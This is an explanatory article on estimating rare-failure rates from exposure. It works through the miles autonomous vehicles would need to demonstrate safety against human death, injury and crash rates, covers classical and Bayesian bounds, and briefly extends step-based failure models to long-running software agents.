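# Exposure statistics for rare failures: autonomous vehicles and long-running software agents

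## What does it mean to measure safety by exposure?

Exposure statistics are methods for estimating how often a system fails, based on a record of how much it has operated. Engineers have long used them for equipment whose failures are rare but serious, such as nuclear protection systems and railway signalling. Since the mid-2010s, self-driving cars have been the best-known example.

Rare failures are hard to measure in any system because there are so few to count. If a machine fails once in ten uses, a hundred uses will produce about ten failures, enough for a fair estimate of the failure rate. If it fails once in ten million uses, a hundred thousand uses will almost certainly produce none. The result would usually be the same for a machine ten times more or less likely to fail. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) describe a further problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous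 Vehicles from Road Testing*. Most companies whose vehicles come anywhere near an acceptable death rate will see no fatal failure in testing, and a company that did see one would have to redesign the vehicle, which could make its earlier data obsolete.

### Exposure, failure rate and the automated vehicle

Exposure is the amount of operation during which a failure could have happened. For cars it is usually measured in miles, though hours or trips would also work. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. A failure is whatever event the assessor chooses to count, which may be a death, a crash of any kind or a near miss, and this choice can change the rate a hundredfold.

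A crash rate requires both a count of crashes and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, note that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes but not their miles. From those reports alone, nobody can tell whether a fleet with fifty crashes drives better or worse than a fleet with ten. The team works for the robotaxi company Waymo, and by their account it was the only developer that had published its miles in a form researchers could use by the end of 2025. They also borrow two criteria for a good unit of exposure from insurance. Expected loss should rise in direct proportion to the unit, and the unit should be cheap to measure and verify. Miles meet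 the second criterion well but the first less well, because some miles are far more dangerous than others.

The standard terms for automated vehicles come from SAE J3016, published by the engineering society SAE International. An automated driving system (ADS), in the definition that ACT Research quotes, is the hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. ANSI (2018) explains that this task includes operating a vehicle in traffic in real time but excludes strategic choices such as where to go. An ADS differs from driver assistance, where a human remains responsible throughout. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the system to work, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics among the possible limits. A failure rate applies only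 within such a domain, so a car built for dry city streets has no known failure rate on a snow-covered motorway, however many city miles it has driven.

Crash records also depend on whether a human driver is in the car. In early road tests, a trained operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over when a failure looked imminent, so the crash record reflected the performance of the ADS and the operator together. Rider-only miles are driven with no human driver in the vehicle, though passengers may be aboard. Nobody is there to take over, so the record reflects the performance of the ADS alone.

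### How often human drivers crash

An ADS is usually compared with human drivers. The 2013 figures for human drivers come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The 2024 figures come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The 2024 crash rate is calculated from that report's totals of 6.18 million police-reported crashes and 3,294 billion miles.

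| Event in the United States | Per 100 million miles, 2013 | Per 100 million miles, 2024 | Average miles between events, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 74 | 1.4 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 188 | 530,000 |

A single car driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, the average speed Kalra and Paddock assume for a test fleet, would take about 380 years to cover 84 million miles. It would cover the average distance between reported crashes in about two and a half years.

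Many publications, including the Waymo paper, give the 2024 death rate as 1.20. That figure comes from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024*, which projected 39,345 deaths. NHTSA later revised the count to 39,254 and the rate to 1.19.

The human fatality rate also changes over time. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.08 in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release of November 2026, puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. The half-year figure is not directly comparable with the 1.10 for all of 2025, because deaths per mile tend to be higher in the second half of the year. The rate varies more by state than by year, with 2025 estimates ranging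 from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico.

The death rate is the most reliable of these figures because the government counts every death but estimates injuries and crashes from a sample of police reports. It changed the design of that sample in 2016, so the small drop in the injury rate between 2013 and 2024 may not reflect a real change. People also fail to report many minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that would raise the 2013 rates to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. Because deaths are also the rarest of these events, an assessor who turns to more common events for more data gets a less certain human benchmark.

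### The Poisson model

To get from a driving record to a failure rate, one needs a model of how failures arise. The usual choice is the Poisson model, named after a French mathematician, which treats failures as events that can strike at any point of the road with the same small chance. Multiply the rate by the miles and the result is the number of failures to expect. The actual number scatters around it by luck. For a record without any failure the model reduces to one formula:

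P(no failure in n miles) = exp(−rate × n)

Here exp is the exponential function. The chance of no failure is 1 when no miles have been driven and falls towards 0 as the expected number of failures grows. To drive n miles without failure, a car must get through each small stretch without failure, so the overall chance is the product of the chances for all the stretches, each just below 1.

A fleet that kills people at the 2013 rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would cause about one death on average over 100 million miles. But the chance that it causes none is exp(−1.09), or 34%, the chance of exactly one is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 30%. Equally safe fleets could therefore easily have records that suggest different levels of safety.

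With less exposure, we can learn almost nothing about rare failures from the record. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none fatal. If its true death rate had equalled that of human drivers, the chance of no deaths over that distance would have been 98.6%. If the rate had been ten times as high, the chance would still have been 87%. Kalra and Paddock report that Virginia Tech researchers compared the fleet with human drivers and found that it might have fewer crashes that damaged only property, but that it had driven too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries and deaths.

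A Bernoulli process is closely related to the Poisson model, but it counts separate trials instead of continuous distance. Each trial, such as a trip, a traffic situation or a single mile, has the same fixed probability of failure. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between the two models as a choice between measuring a rate per mile and a probability per trial. When failures are as rare as fatal crashes, both models give practically the same numbers.

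### Three assumptions

The formula assumes that failures are independent, that the failure rate is constant, and that the test miles resemble the miles of later use. None of these assumptions holds exactly on a real road.

Independence means that a failure in one mile doesn't change the chance of failure in any other mile. Deaths are not independent, because one crash can kill several people. In 2024, the 39,254 deaths in the United States occurred in 36,297 fatal crashes. Counting crashes instead of deaths removes this problem, but other kinds of clustering are harder to remove. The cars of one fleet run the same software, and a fault that a particular road layout exposes may appear in many of them in the same week. Clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. At the same average failure rate, clustered failures leave longer gaps between clusters, so a system with a poor rate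 is more likely to get through a test without a failure.

The constant rate is in doubt because developers update the software while they test. The formula still holds if "rate" means the average over the miles actually driven, but that average may not hold for next month's software. Zhao and colleagues (2019) partly defend the assumption. Many vehicles carry simple safety subsystems that do not depend on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. If these subsystems catch most errors, the reliability of the whole car could stay roughly level while the learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation. New software makes new kinds of error, which the subsystems may catch less well.

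The last assumption concerns the mixture of conditions. In software engineering, an operational profile is the relative frequency of each kind of situation in real use. An operational design domain lists the situations a car may meet, but not how often it will meet them, so two test programmes within one domain can have very different exposure. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of an ADS in San Francisco, where the early test areas had a human crash rate below the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved towards denser districts, and the human crash rate for its new mixture of miles was more than 30% above that average. A failure rate from the early phase would have been a poor guide to the later phase, even with identical software.

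Zhao and colleagues (2025) judge that such models can still be a useful approximation in practice. That seems right for the assumptions of independence and a constant crash rate, because a careful assessor can often see violations in the data, such as bunched crashes or a drifting rate. A mismatch between test miles and later miles is harder to detect from the test record, because the record covers only the test miles.

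### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

Even if every assumption held, a finite record could not determine the failure rate exactly. It could only rule out rates too high to be consistent with what happened. The 95% upper confidence bound is the threshold above which rates are ruled out. For a record with no failures, it is the failure rate at which such a record would have had a 5% chance of occurring. At any higher rate, the chance would have been smaller.

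Google's cars drove 1.3 million miles without a death, which puts the upper bound on their death rate at about 230 per 100 million miles, some 210 times the human rate. Nobody believed the cars were that dangerous, and operators were on board to prevent serious crashes. The bound is that high because 1.3 million miles is too little driving to rule out even a death rate far above the human one.

The 95% means that over many repetitions of the whole test, the bound would come out above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound from any one test, a reading that Kalra and Paddock carefully avoid in their notes. The true rate is a fixed number, so once the data are in, it either lies below the bound or does not. If twenty companies tested vehicles that all fail at exactly the rate of the bound, on average one would finish without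 a failure, and it could publish the same bound as a company whose vehicle is nearly perfect. The 95% level is a convention; other fields use 99%, and carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components.

A Bayesian credible bound lets an assessor state the probability that the failure rate is below a given value, which is what most people want to know. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses her beliefs before the test, and updates it with the record. The 95% credible bound is the rate below which 95% of the updated distribution's probability lies, so she can say that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability, provided that she stands by her prior.

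The proviso matters a great deal when failures are rare. An assessor might think it equally likely that a vehicle matches the human death rate of 2013 or has a rate ten times higher. After 1.3 million miles without a death, her probability for the lower rate would rise from 50% to 53%. A colleague who started at 10% would move to 11%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree almost as much as before because the record is so short. After 100 million miles without a death, both would be practically certain of the lower rate.

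Zhao and colleagues (2019) warn that, with few or no failures, an assumption made in the prior for mathematical convenience can determine the result. If the prior treats every failure probability as equally likely, the Bayesian and classical calculations of the failure-free miles needed to support a given claim differ by only one mile, although the two methods' claims mean different things.

### Software agents

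The same question arises for software agents, programs in which an AI model works on a task through a long series of actions. In each step, the agent reads its context, which holds the instructions and the results so far, then chooses an action and receives the result. A run is the whole sequence of steps from start to stop. Steps can take the place of miles, and the Bernoulli form of the model fits them directly. If an agent made a serious error in one step out of 10,000, a tester who watched 100 steps would see no serious errors 99% of the time, but a run of 1,000 steps would contain at least one almost 10% of the time.

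The assumptions are harder to justify for agents than for cars. Each step an agent takes starts from the context left by earlier steps, so an early mistake can make later ones more likely, and the chance of failure at the next step (the hazard) may change as the run gets longer. Many runs also end before a failure occurs, which shows only that the agent lasted that long.

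## How many miles would it take to demonstrate a low failure rate?

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before carmakers did. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates that flight software must meet. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. With one copy under test, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is still 114 years, and test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

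Even then, a single failure is weak evidence. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the better system. If she stops at the first failure, she will accept the worse one more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, but the test takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

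Butler and Finelli also examined several ways to avoid the long wait, including repairing the software during the test and extrapolating from its improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement once the programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The extrapolation also depends on the trend holding at failure rates far below any the experimenters observed.

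Another way was to have three teams write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. However, independence is hard to establish. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Those versions failed often enough for testing to reveal joint failures. With better programs, a tester could run the system for 100 years without a joint failure, conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

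Faster testing helps only when the system receives inputs slowly. In Butler and Finelli's example, if a system receives one input a day and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on proving it by experiment, and they liked neither. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that the drafters of IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-related electronics, recommend statistical testing for the most critical software but accept that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

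Cars face a milder requirement than the flight software, which may fail only once in 10 billion hours. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate of 2013 was about one death in 3.7 million hours of driving. Butler and Finelli set the threshold for "ultrareliability" at one failure in 10 million hours, so human drivers fall just short of it. Cars also come in large fleets, and each car adds to the exposure, which makes it worth calculating how many miles a fleet would need.

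### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is below a benchmark, how far it must drive to measure its rate to a given precision, and how far it must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. For deaths, the answers range from 275 million to 11 billion miles, but people often quote one as if it answered another question.

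The failure-free calculation starts with a single mile. If F is the probability of a failure in that mile, then R = 1 − F is the probability of getting through it safely. The probability of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times. A fleet with exactly that reliability would therefore complete n clean miles with probability R^n, and the confidence C that a clean record supports is the remainder:

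C = 1 − R^n

Solving for n gives the miles required:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The natural logarithm, ln, is the inverse of exp. For 95% confidence, we use ln(0.05), which is −3.00. For the 2013 rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891 and ln(R) is −0.0000000109. Dividing −3.00 by −0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles.

When failures are this rare, the logarithm of R is almost equal to −F, so the formula simplifies to n = 3/F. Rearranged, it gives the "rule of three": after n units of exposure without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical authors first discussed the rule in 1975,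 and it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

The 3 in the rule comes from the 95% confidence level. At 99% it becomes 4.6, and the fleet needs 422 million miles. At 50% it becomes 0.69, and 64 million miles are enough.

The required distance depends just as heavily on the target failure rate. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a target of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles requires 844 million miles, including a safety factor of 2 that doubles the distance. The same formula appears in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the tester divides −ln(α) by the acceptable rate, where α is 1 − C. The test fails if a single hazardous event occurs within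 that distance, and the tester must also show that the routes cover the relevant hazards.

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of in 2016, driving 25 miles an hour around the clock. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so 275 million miles would take 12.5 years. The time is inversely proportional to the size of the fleet, so 2,500 cars at the same pace would need six months. Robotaxi fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, although real cars have to stop to charge or refuel.

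### When the fleet does kill someone

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. Kalra and Paddock expected fatal crashes during testing, and in a footnote they give the general formula for a test with failures. As before, the tester looks for the distance over which a fleet at the benchmark rate would have only a 5% chance of doing at least as well as the real fleet. If the real fleet has had no deaths, this is the distance over which the benchmark fleet would average 3.00 deaths. If the real fleet has had one death, the average rises to 4.74, because a fleet that averages 4.74 deaths has a 5% chance of causing one or none.

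| Deaths during the test | Multiplier | Miles needed at the 2013 death rate (1.09) | Miles needed at the 2024 death rate (1.19) | Chance that a car 80% safer than the 2013 rate would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 252 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 399 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 529 million | 87% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 652 million | 93% |

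At the 2013 rate, the first death adds about 160 million miles to the distance the fleet must drive, and each of the next two adds about 140 million or a little less. The demonstration is still possible after a death, but it takes substantially more driving. The failure-free figure is lower for 2024 than for 2013 only because human drivers had a higher death rate in 2024, which is easier to match.

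The last column gives the chance that a car with one-fifth of the human death rate would have no more deaths than the row allows. Such a car would cause 0.6 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would fail a test that allows no deaths over that distance 45% of the time. It is much more likely to pass a test that allows two deaths over 578 million miles, while a car that matches the human death rate would still pass only 5% of the time.

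Before the test starts, the tester must decide how many deaths to allow. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, has one, and then extends the test to 435 million miles in the hope of avoiding a second. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance.

The US military has a different rule of thumb with a similar name, the "three times rule". STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, illustrates it with a hypothetical drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. The testers fly it for 300 hours and accept it if it fails no more than once. This gives only 80% confidence, because a drone that averages exactly 100 hours has a 20% chance of passing. If the drone does not fail at all in the 300 hours, the rule of three gives 95%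 confidence.

### Measuring the rate precisely

A tester can show that a fleet's death rate is below 1.09 without knowing the rate itself. To estimate the rate, the tester divides deaths by miles driven, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of deaths. In the Poisson model, a count typically varies by about its square root, so a count of 100 varies by about 10, or 10%, and a count of 4 by about 2, or 50%.

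A two-sided 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times this scatter on each side of the estimate, so the relative error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. For an error of 20%, Kalra and Paddock get (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers in 2013 would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many, which would take the 100 cars about 400 years.

Halving the error requires observing four times as many deaths, which takes about four times as many miles. An error of 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, an error of 10% about 35 billion, and an error of 5% about 140 billion. Human drivers in the US together cover about 9 billion miles a day, enough to reach a 20% error in roughly a day.

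Developers cannot estimate a new vehicle's death rate to within 20% until its fleet has had about 96 deaths. No developer would continue a test for that long, so an estimate this precise can only come from vehicles already in wide use.

### Showing that a car is safer than human drivers

A policymaker usually wants to know whether the car is safer than human drivers. The tester assumes it is not, and rejects that assumption only if the upper confidence bound on the car's failure rate is below the human rate. The tester may still declare the car safer when it is not, a risk that the 95% confidence level limits to 5%, or fail to declare it safer when it is. Kalra and Paddock consider the second error less alarming to most people but still serious, because it could delay a useful technology while human drivers continue to kill people.

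Statistical power is the probability of avoiding the second error. A test with 80% power will detect a real improvement of the stated size four times out of five. Power depends on the size of the improvement, so nobody can calculate it without first guessing how safe the car really is. Kalra and Paddock's formula combines these pieces:

n = a × ((1.645 + z) / (h − a))²

Here h is the human death rate and a is the car's assumed rate. The number 1.645 comes from the 95% one-sided confidence level, and z is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80%.

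A car with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers in 2013 would have 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. For this car, the formula with z at 0 gives about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause 54 deaths on average and the car would cause 43. An observed count of 43 has an upper bound of 54, so the car passes if its count is 43 or lower. Chance alone puts the count above or below 43 about equally often, so the power is 50%. A company that planned such a test would need centuries of driving for an even chance of passing.

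For 80% power, the fleet must drive further, until its average death count is well below the pass mark. This takes 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100 cars. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99 on average, while the pass mark is about 106.

Smaller improvements take far more miles to detect because the required distance is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates. If the car is only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Their fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive that far. The improvement is a quarter as large as in the previous example, which multiplies the miles by sixteen, and the car's slightly higher death rate accounts for the rest of the increase.

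Their main results for deaths, injuries and crashes, with the years that the 100-car fleet would need, are as follows:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures on the way, so the rate is at most the benchmark | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
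| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% below the benchmark, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so demonstrating a low injury rate takes about one-seventieth of the miles. Only the injury and crash columns contain distances that a developer in 2016 could have hoped to reach. The two shortest assume that the fleet never injures anyone or never crashes, but Google's test fleet had already had both crashes and injuries. Kalra and Paddock judged that for injuries and crashes, too, the mileage would be impractical unless the car was at least 25% better than human drivers.

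Paddock went further when the report came out, saying in Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. This is clearly true for deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.1 over that distance, but it is too strong for injuries. Human drivers would cause 7.7 reported injuries in 10 million miles, and if a fleet caused two or fewer, the upper confidence bound on its injury rate would be below the human rate. A fleet with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would cause two or fewer about four times in five.

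### Why a much safer car is easier to prove and harder to measure

The largest mileages in the table are for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. A much safer car needs fewer miles, but the formula above no longer gives the right number. It relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for 30 or more expected failures. At 80% power, that condition fails once the car is more than about 31% safer than human drivers, yet they apply the results to improvements of up to 90%.

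For a car that is 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right because even a car that never kills anyone needs 275 million. The multipliers for observed deaths give a correct answer of 578 million miles with up to two deaths allowed, a test the car has an 87% chance of passing. The imaginary fleet would need about 26 years to drive that far, compared with 518 years to test a car that is 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that 100 cars could not practically drive the distance therefore still holds, but a fleet of several thousand could do it in a year or less.

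To measure the same car's death rate to within 20%, the tester would need 44 billion miles, five times as many as for a car that is as safe as human drivers. She still needs to observe 96 deaths, and the safer car causes them at a fifth of the rate.

The safer the car, the fewer miles it takes to show that it is safer than human drivers, but the more miles it takes to estimate its death rate precisely. Showing that it is safer requires only a clear gap between the deaths human drivers would have caused and the deaths that occurred. Over 578 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths and the car 1.3, so the gap soon becomes too wide to attribute to chance. A precise estimate requires many deaths, and a safe car causes very few.

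A company could therefore have good evidence that its car is safer than human drivers without knowing by how much. With two deaths in 578 million miles, its best estimate would be 0.35 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the human rate. The upper bound would still be 1.09, the same as the human rate, so quoting the estimate alone would greatly overstate the evidence.

### An uncertain and moving benchmark

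Kalra and Paddock call their mileage figures optimistic because they chose assumptions that keep the mileage as low as possible. The most important assumption is that the human rate is known and fixed. They question this because one year's figures only estimate the underlying rate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the human rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. A tester who treated the human rate as uncertain would need more miles, because the test would compare two estimates.

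For deaths, chance variation in the human figure matters least, since the 2013 count of 32,719 scatters by only about 0.6%. The rate changes much more over time. NHTSA estimates that it fell by almost 8% between 2024 and 2025, more than the 5% improvement that would take 215 billion miles to detect. An unchanged car could therefore be 5% safer than human drivers when its test began and more dangerous than they were a year later.

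The failure-free distance also varies by state, from about 190 million miles at New Mexico's estimated death rate for 2025 to about 640 million at Rhode Island's. Excluding motorcyclists would lower the human death rate and raise the required distance, because they die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Kalra and Paddock included them because automated cars could in principle replace all road travel, and could also reduce deaths among the remaining motorcyclists.

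Testing could take fewer miles if the public would accept cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers. A tester could then run a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the car is not worse by more than an agreed margin. Someone would have to justify that margin to the families of the people killed. Kalra and Paddock mention this kind of test without working it out. With a margin of 10% and a car that is really 20% safer than human drivers, their formula gives about 5 billion miles at 80% power, less than half of the original 11 billion. The 100-car fleet would still need about 230 years to drive that far.

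In the journal version of their report, also from 2016, Kalra and Paddock add that a test lasting years may need even more miles, because the developers will improve the cars during it.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, the automated-vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman (2025) calls the RAND paper dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations at length. He writes that every software update, perhaps weekly, or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier miles. Companies also have an incentive to pick a flattering human benchmark, for instance by comparing their low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving. He adds that a good average can hide risks that people would not accept, such as negligent driving or a shift of danger from one group of road users to another.

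None of these objections makes the arithmetic wrong. Updates and changing conditions mean that a developer needs more evidence than the mileage figures suggest, and a flattering benchmark makes an unsafe car look acceptable. No number of miles would answer Koopman's last objection. A fleet could drive 11 billion miles and show that it kills fewer people than human drivers, and the public might still reject it if most of the people it killed were pedestrians.

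Kalra and Paddock recommended using other methods alongside road testing, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios, rather than delaying the release of automated cars until they had driven enough miles to demonstrate a low failure rate. They doubted that even these methods could establish safety before release, so they proposed pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability. Regulators would review the evidence from these programmes at set intervals and change the safety requirements as the miles accumulated.

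## Can earlier evidence reduce the miles, and does it survive a software update?

The figure of 275 million failure-free miles applies when the tester knows only how far the car has driven and that it has killed nobody. Real developers know more than that. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, made this point in December 2025, in the mailing-list discussion where Koopman called the RAND paper dated. He wrote that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, which give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road. He accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, but thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim.

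He also separates this from the question of whether a car already in wide use has proved safe enough. Aviation regulators can see from accident statistics that most large airliners have been safe. But when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be another safe one or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before the manufacturer corrects the design.

Hars, writing on his website Driverless Future soon after the RAND report, objected that it also neglects evidence from the test itself. Miles without deaths still produce injuries and minor crashes, and a car that is much better than human drivers at avoiding these is probably better at avoiding fatal crashes too. If deaths were as large a share of injuries for the car as for human drivers, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a human-level death rate as well. Hars concedes that the share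 will differ, but finds it hard to see why a car with few minor crashes would have many fatal ones. One possible reason is that a car could handle ordinary traffic very well but fail badly in a rare situation at high speed. His argument justifies more confidence than a count of deaths alone, but does not establish how much more.

### Updating a belief about the rate

Bayesian updating can combine such earlier evidence with the test record. The assessor needs a prior for the failure rate, usually a gamma distribution, which is defined over the positive numbers and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/*b*, and it works like a record of *a* failures in *b* miles of earlier driving. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the updating rule in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*: after *x* failures in *n* further miles, *a* becomes *a* + *x* and *b* becomes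 *b* + *n*.

If the assessor starts with a = 1 and b = 100 million miles, the prior mean is one death per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, b is 200 million and the mean has halved. After 300 million in total, the mean is a quarter of its starting value.

An assessor who wants to assume as little as possible can set b to zero, but she still has to choose a. Setting a = 1 gives a uniform prior, under which all rates are equally likely, and the distance for the 2013 human death rate is the same 275 million miles as in the classical calculation. Setting a = ½ gives the Jeffreys prior, which gives consistent answers whether she works with the rate itself or a transformation such as its logarithm. This prior puts more weight on low rates, so the multiplier falls from 3.00 to 1.92 and the distance to 176 million miles.

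Both priors are conventions for expressing ignorance, so the 99 million miles between these two answers come from the choice of convention, not from any knowledge of the car. With no deaths in the record, that choice changes the required distance by more than a third. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an even more neutral prior, with *a* close to zero, does not produce a valid probability distribution after a test with no failures.

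### How little a clean record adds

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly interested in how long a system would keep working after a successful test. With a gamma prior, the probability of getting through a further t hours or miles without failure is

P(no failure in the next t) = ((b + n) / (b + n + t))^a

With the uniform prior, this becomes n/(n + t), so the system has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. A fleet with 275 million failure-free miles would have an even chance of another 275 million. Reaching a median time to failure of a billion hours this way would require observing a billion hours of failure-free operation.

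A stronger prior shortens the test only if the assessor already believes most of the conclusion. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, but the testers can run it for only a thousand. One prior that makes the thousand hours sufficient has a = 0.11 and b = 837. Under this prior, the program already had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, and the test raises that chance to 50%. Under another such prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance was 49.9% before the test.

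The thousand hours are a thousandth of the time the program has to work, so they can hardly distinguish a good program from a bad one. An assessor with a weak prior can claim reliable operation for little more than the length of the test, and one with a strong prior ends up believing roughly what she believed before it. Littlewood and Strigini say that a classical analysis leads to the same conclusion, and that better statistical techniques won't help because there is too little evidence.

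### The least favourable prior

A gamma curve also makes the assessor assume much more than she knows. She may have good grounds to be 90% confident that a car's death rate is below some level, but she rarely has grounds for saying how her confidence is spread over all the possible rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a form of conservative Bayesian inference that uses only the beliefs she can justify.

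She begins with an engineering goal, the death rate the developers aimed for. In the worked example this is a hundredth of the 2013 human rate, or about 0.011 deaths per 100 million miles. She then states how confident she is, before any road test, that the car meets this goal. She also sets a floor, a death rate that no car can beat, since a tyre may burst even if the software is perfect. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in a quadrillion miles.

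Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the lowest probability, after the test, that the car's rate is below the claimed bound. Zhao and colleagues prove that this least favourable prior always puts all its probability on just two rates. If the test was free of deaths, the probability she gave to the car meeting the goal falls exactly at the goal, the highest rate that still meets it. The rest falls just above the bound, because a car that barely misses the claim is more likely to get through the test without a death than one that misses it by more.

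The calculation is then a matter of odds. An assessor who is 90% confident starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A car at the goal would almost certainly drive 64 million miles without a death, while a car at the human rate would do so about half the time, so every 64 million clean miles double the odds. She needs a little more than one doubling, or 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs more than seven doublings, or 476 million miles. With θ for the prior confidence, p for the claimed bound and ε for the goal, the formula is

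n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

| Starting belief | Miles without a death for 95% probability of a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 275 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 million |
| 10% confident that the car meets the goal | 476 million |
| 50% confident | 273 million |
| 90% confident | 69 million |
| 95% confident | none |

The 10% and 90% rows come from Zhao and colleagues, and the 50% and 95% rows follow from the formula. The method requires fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's calculation when the assessor thinks the car is more likely than not to meet the goal, and more when she doubts it. A sceptic needs more miles because her worst case is a car that is only just too dangerous, which is hard to tell from a safe one.

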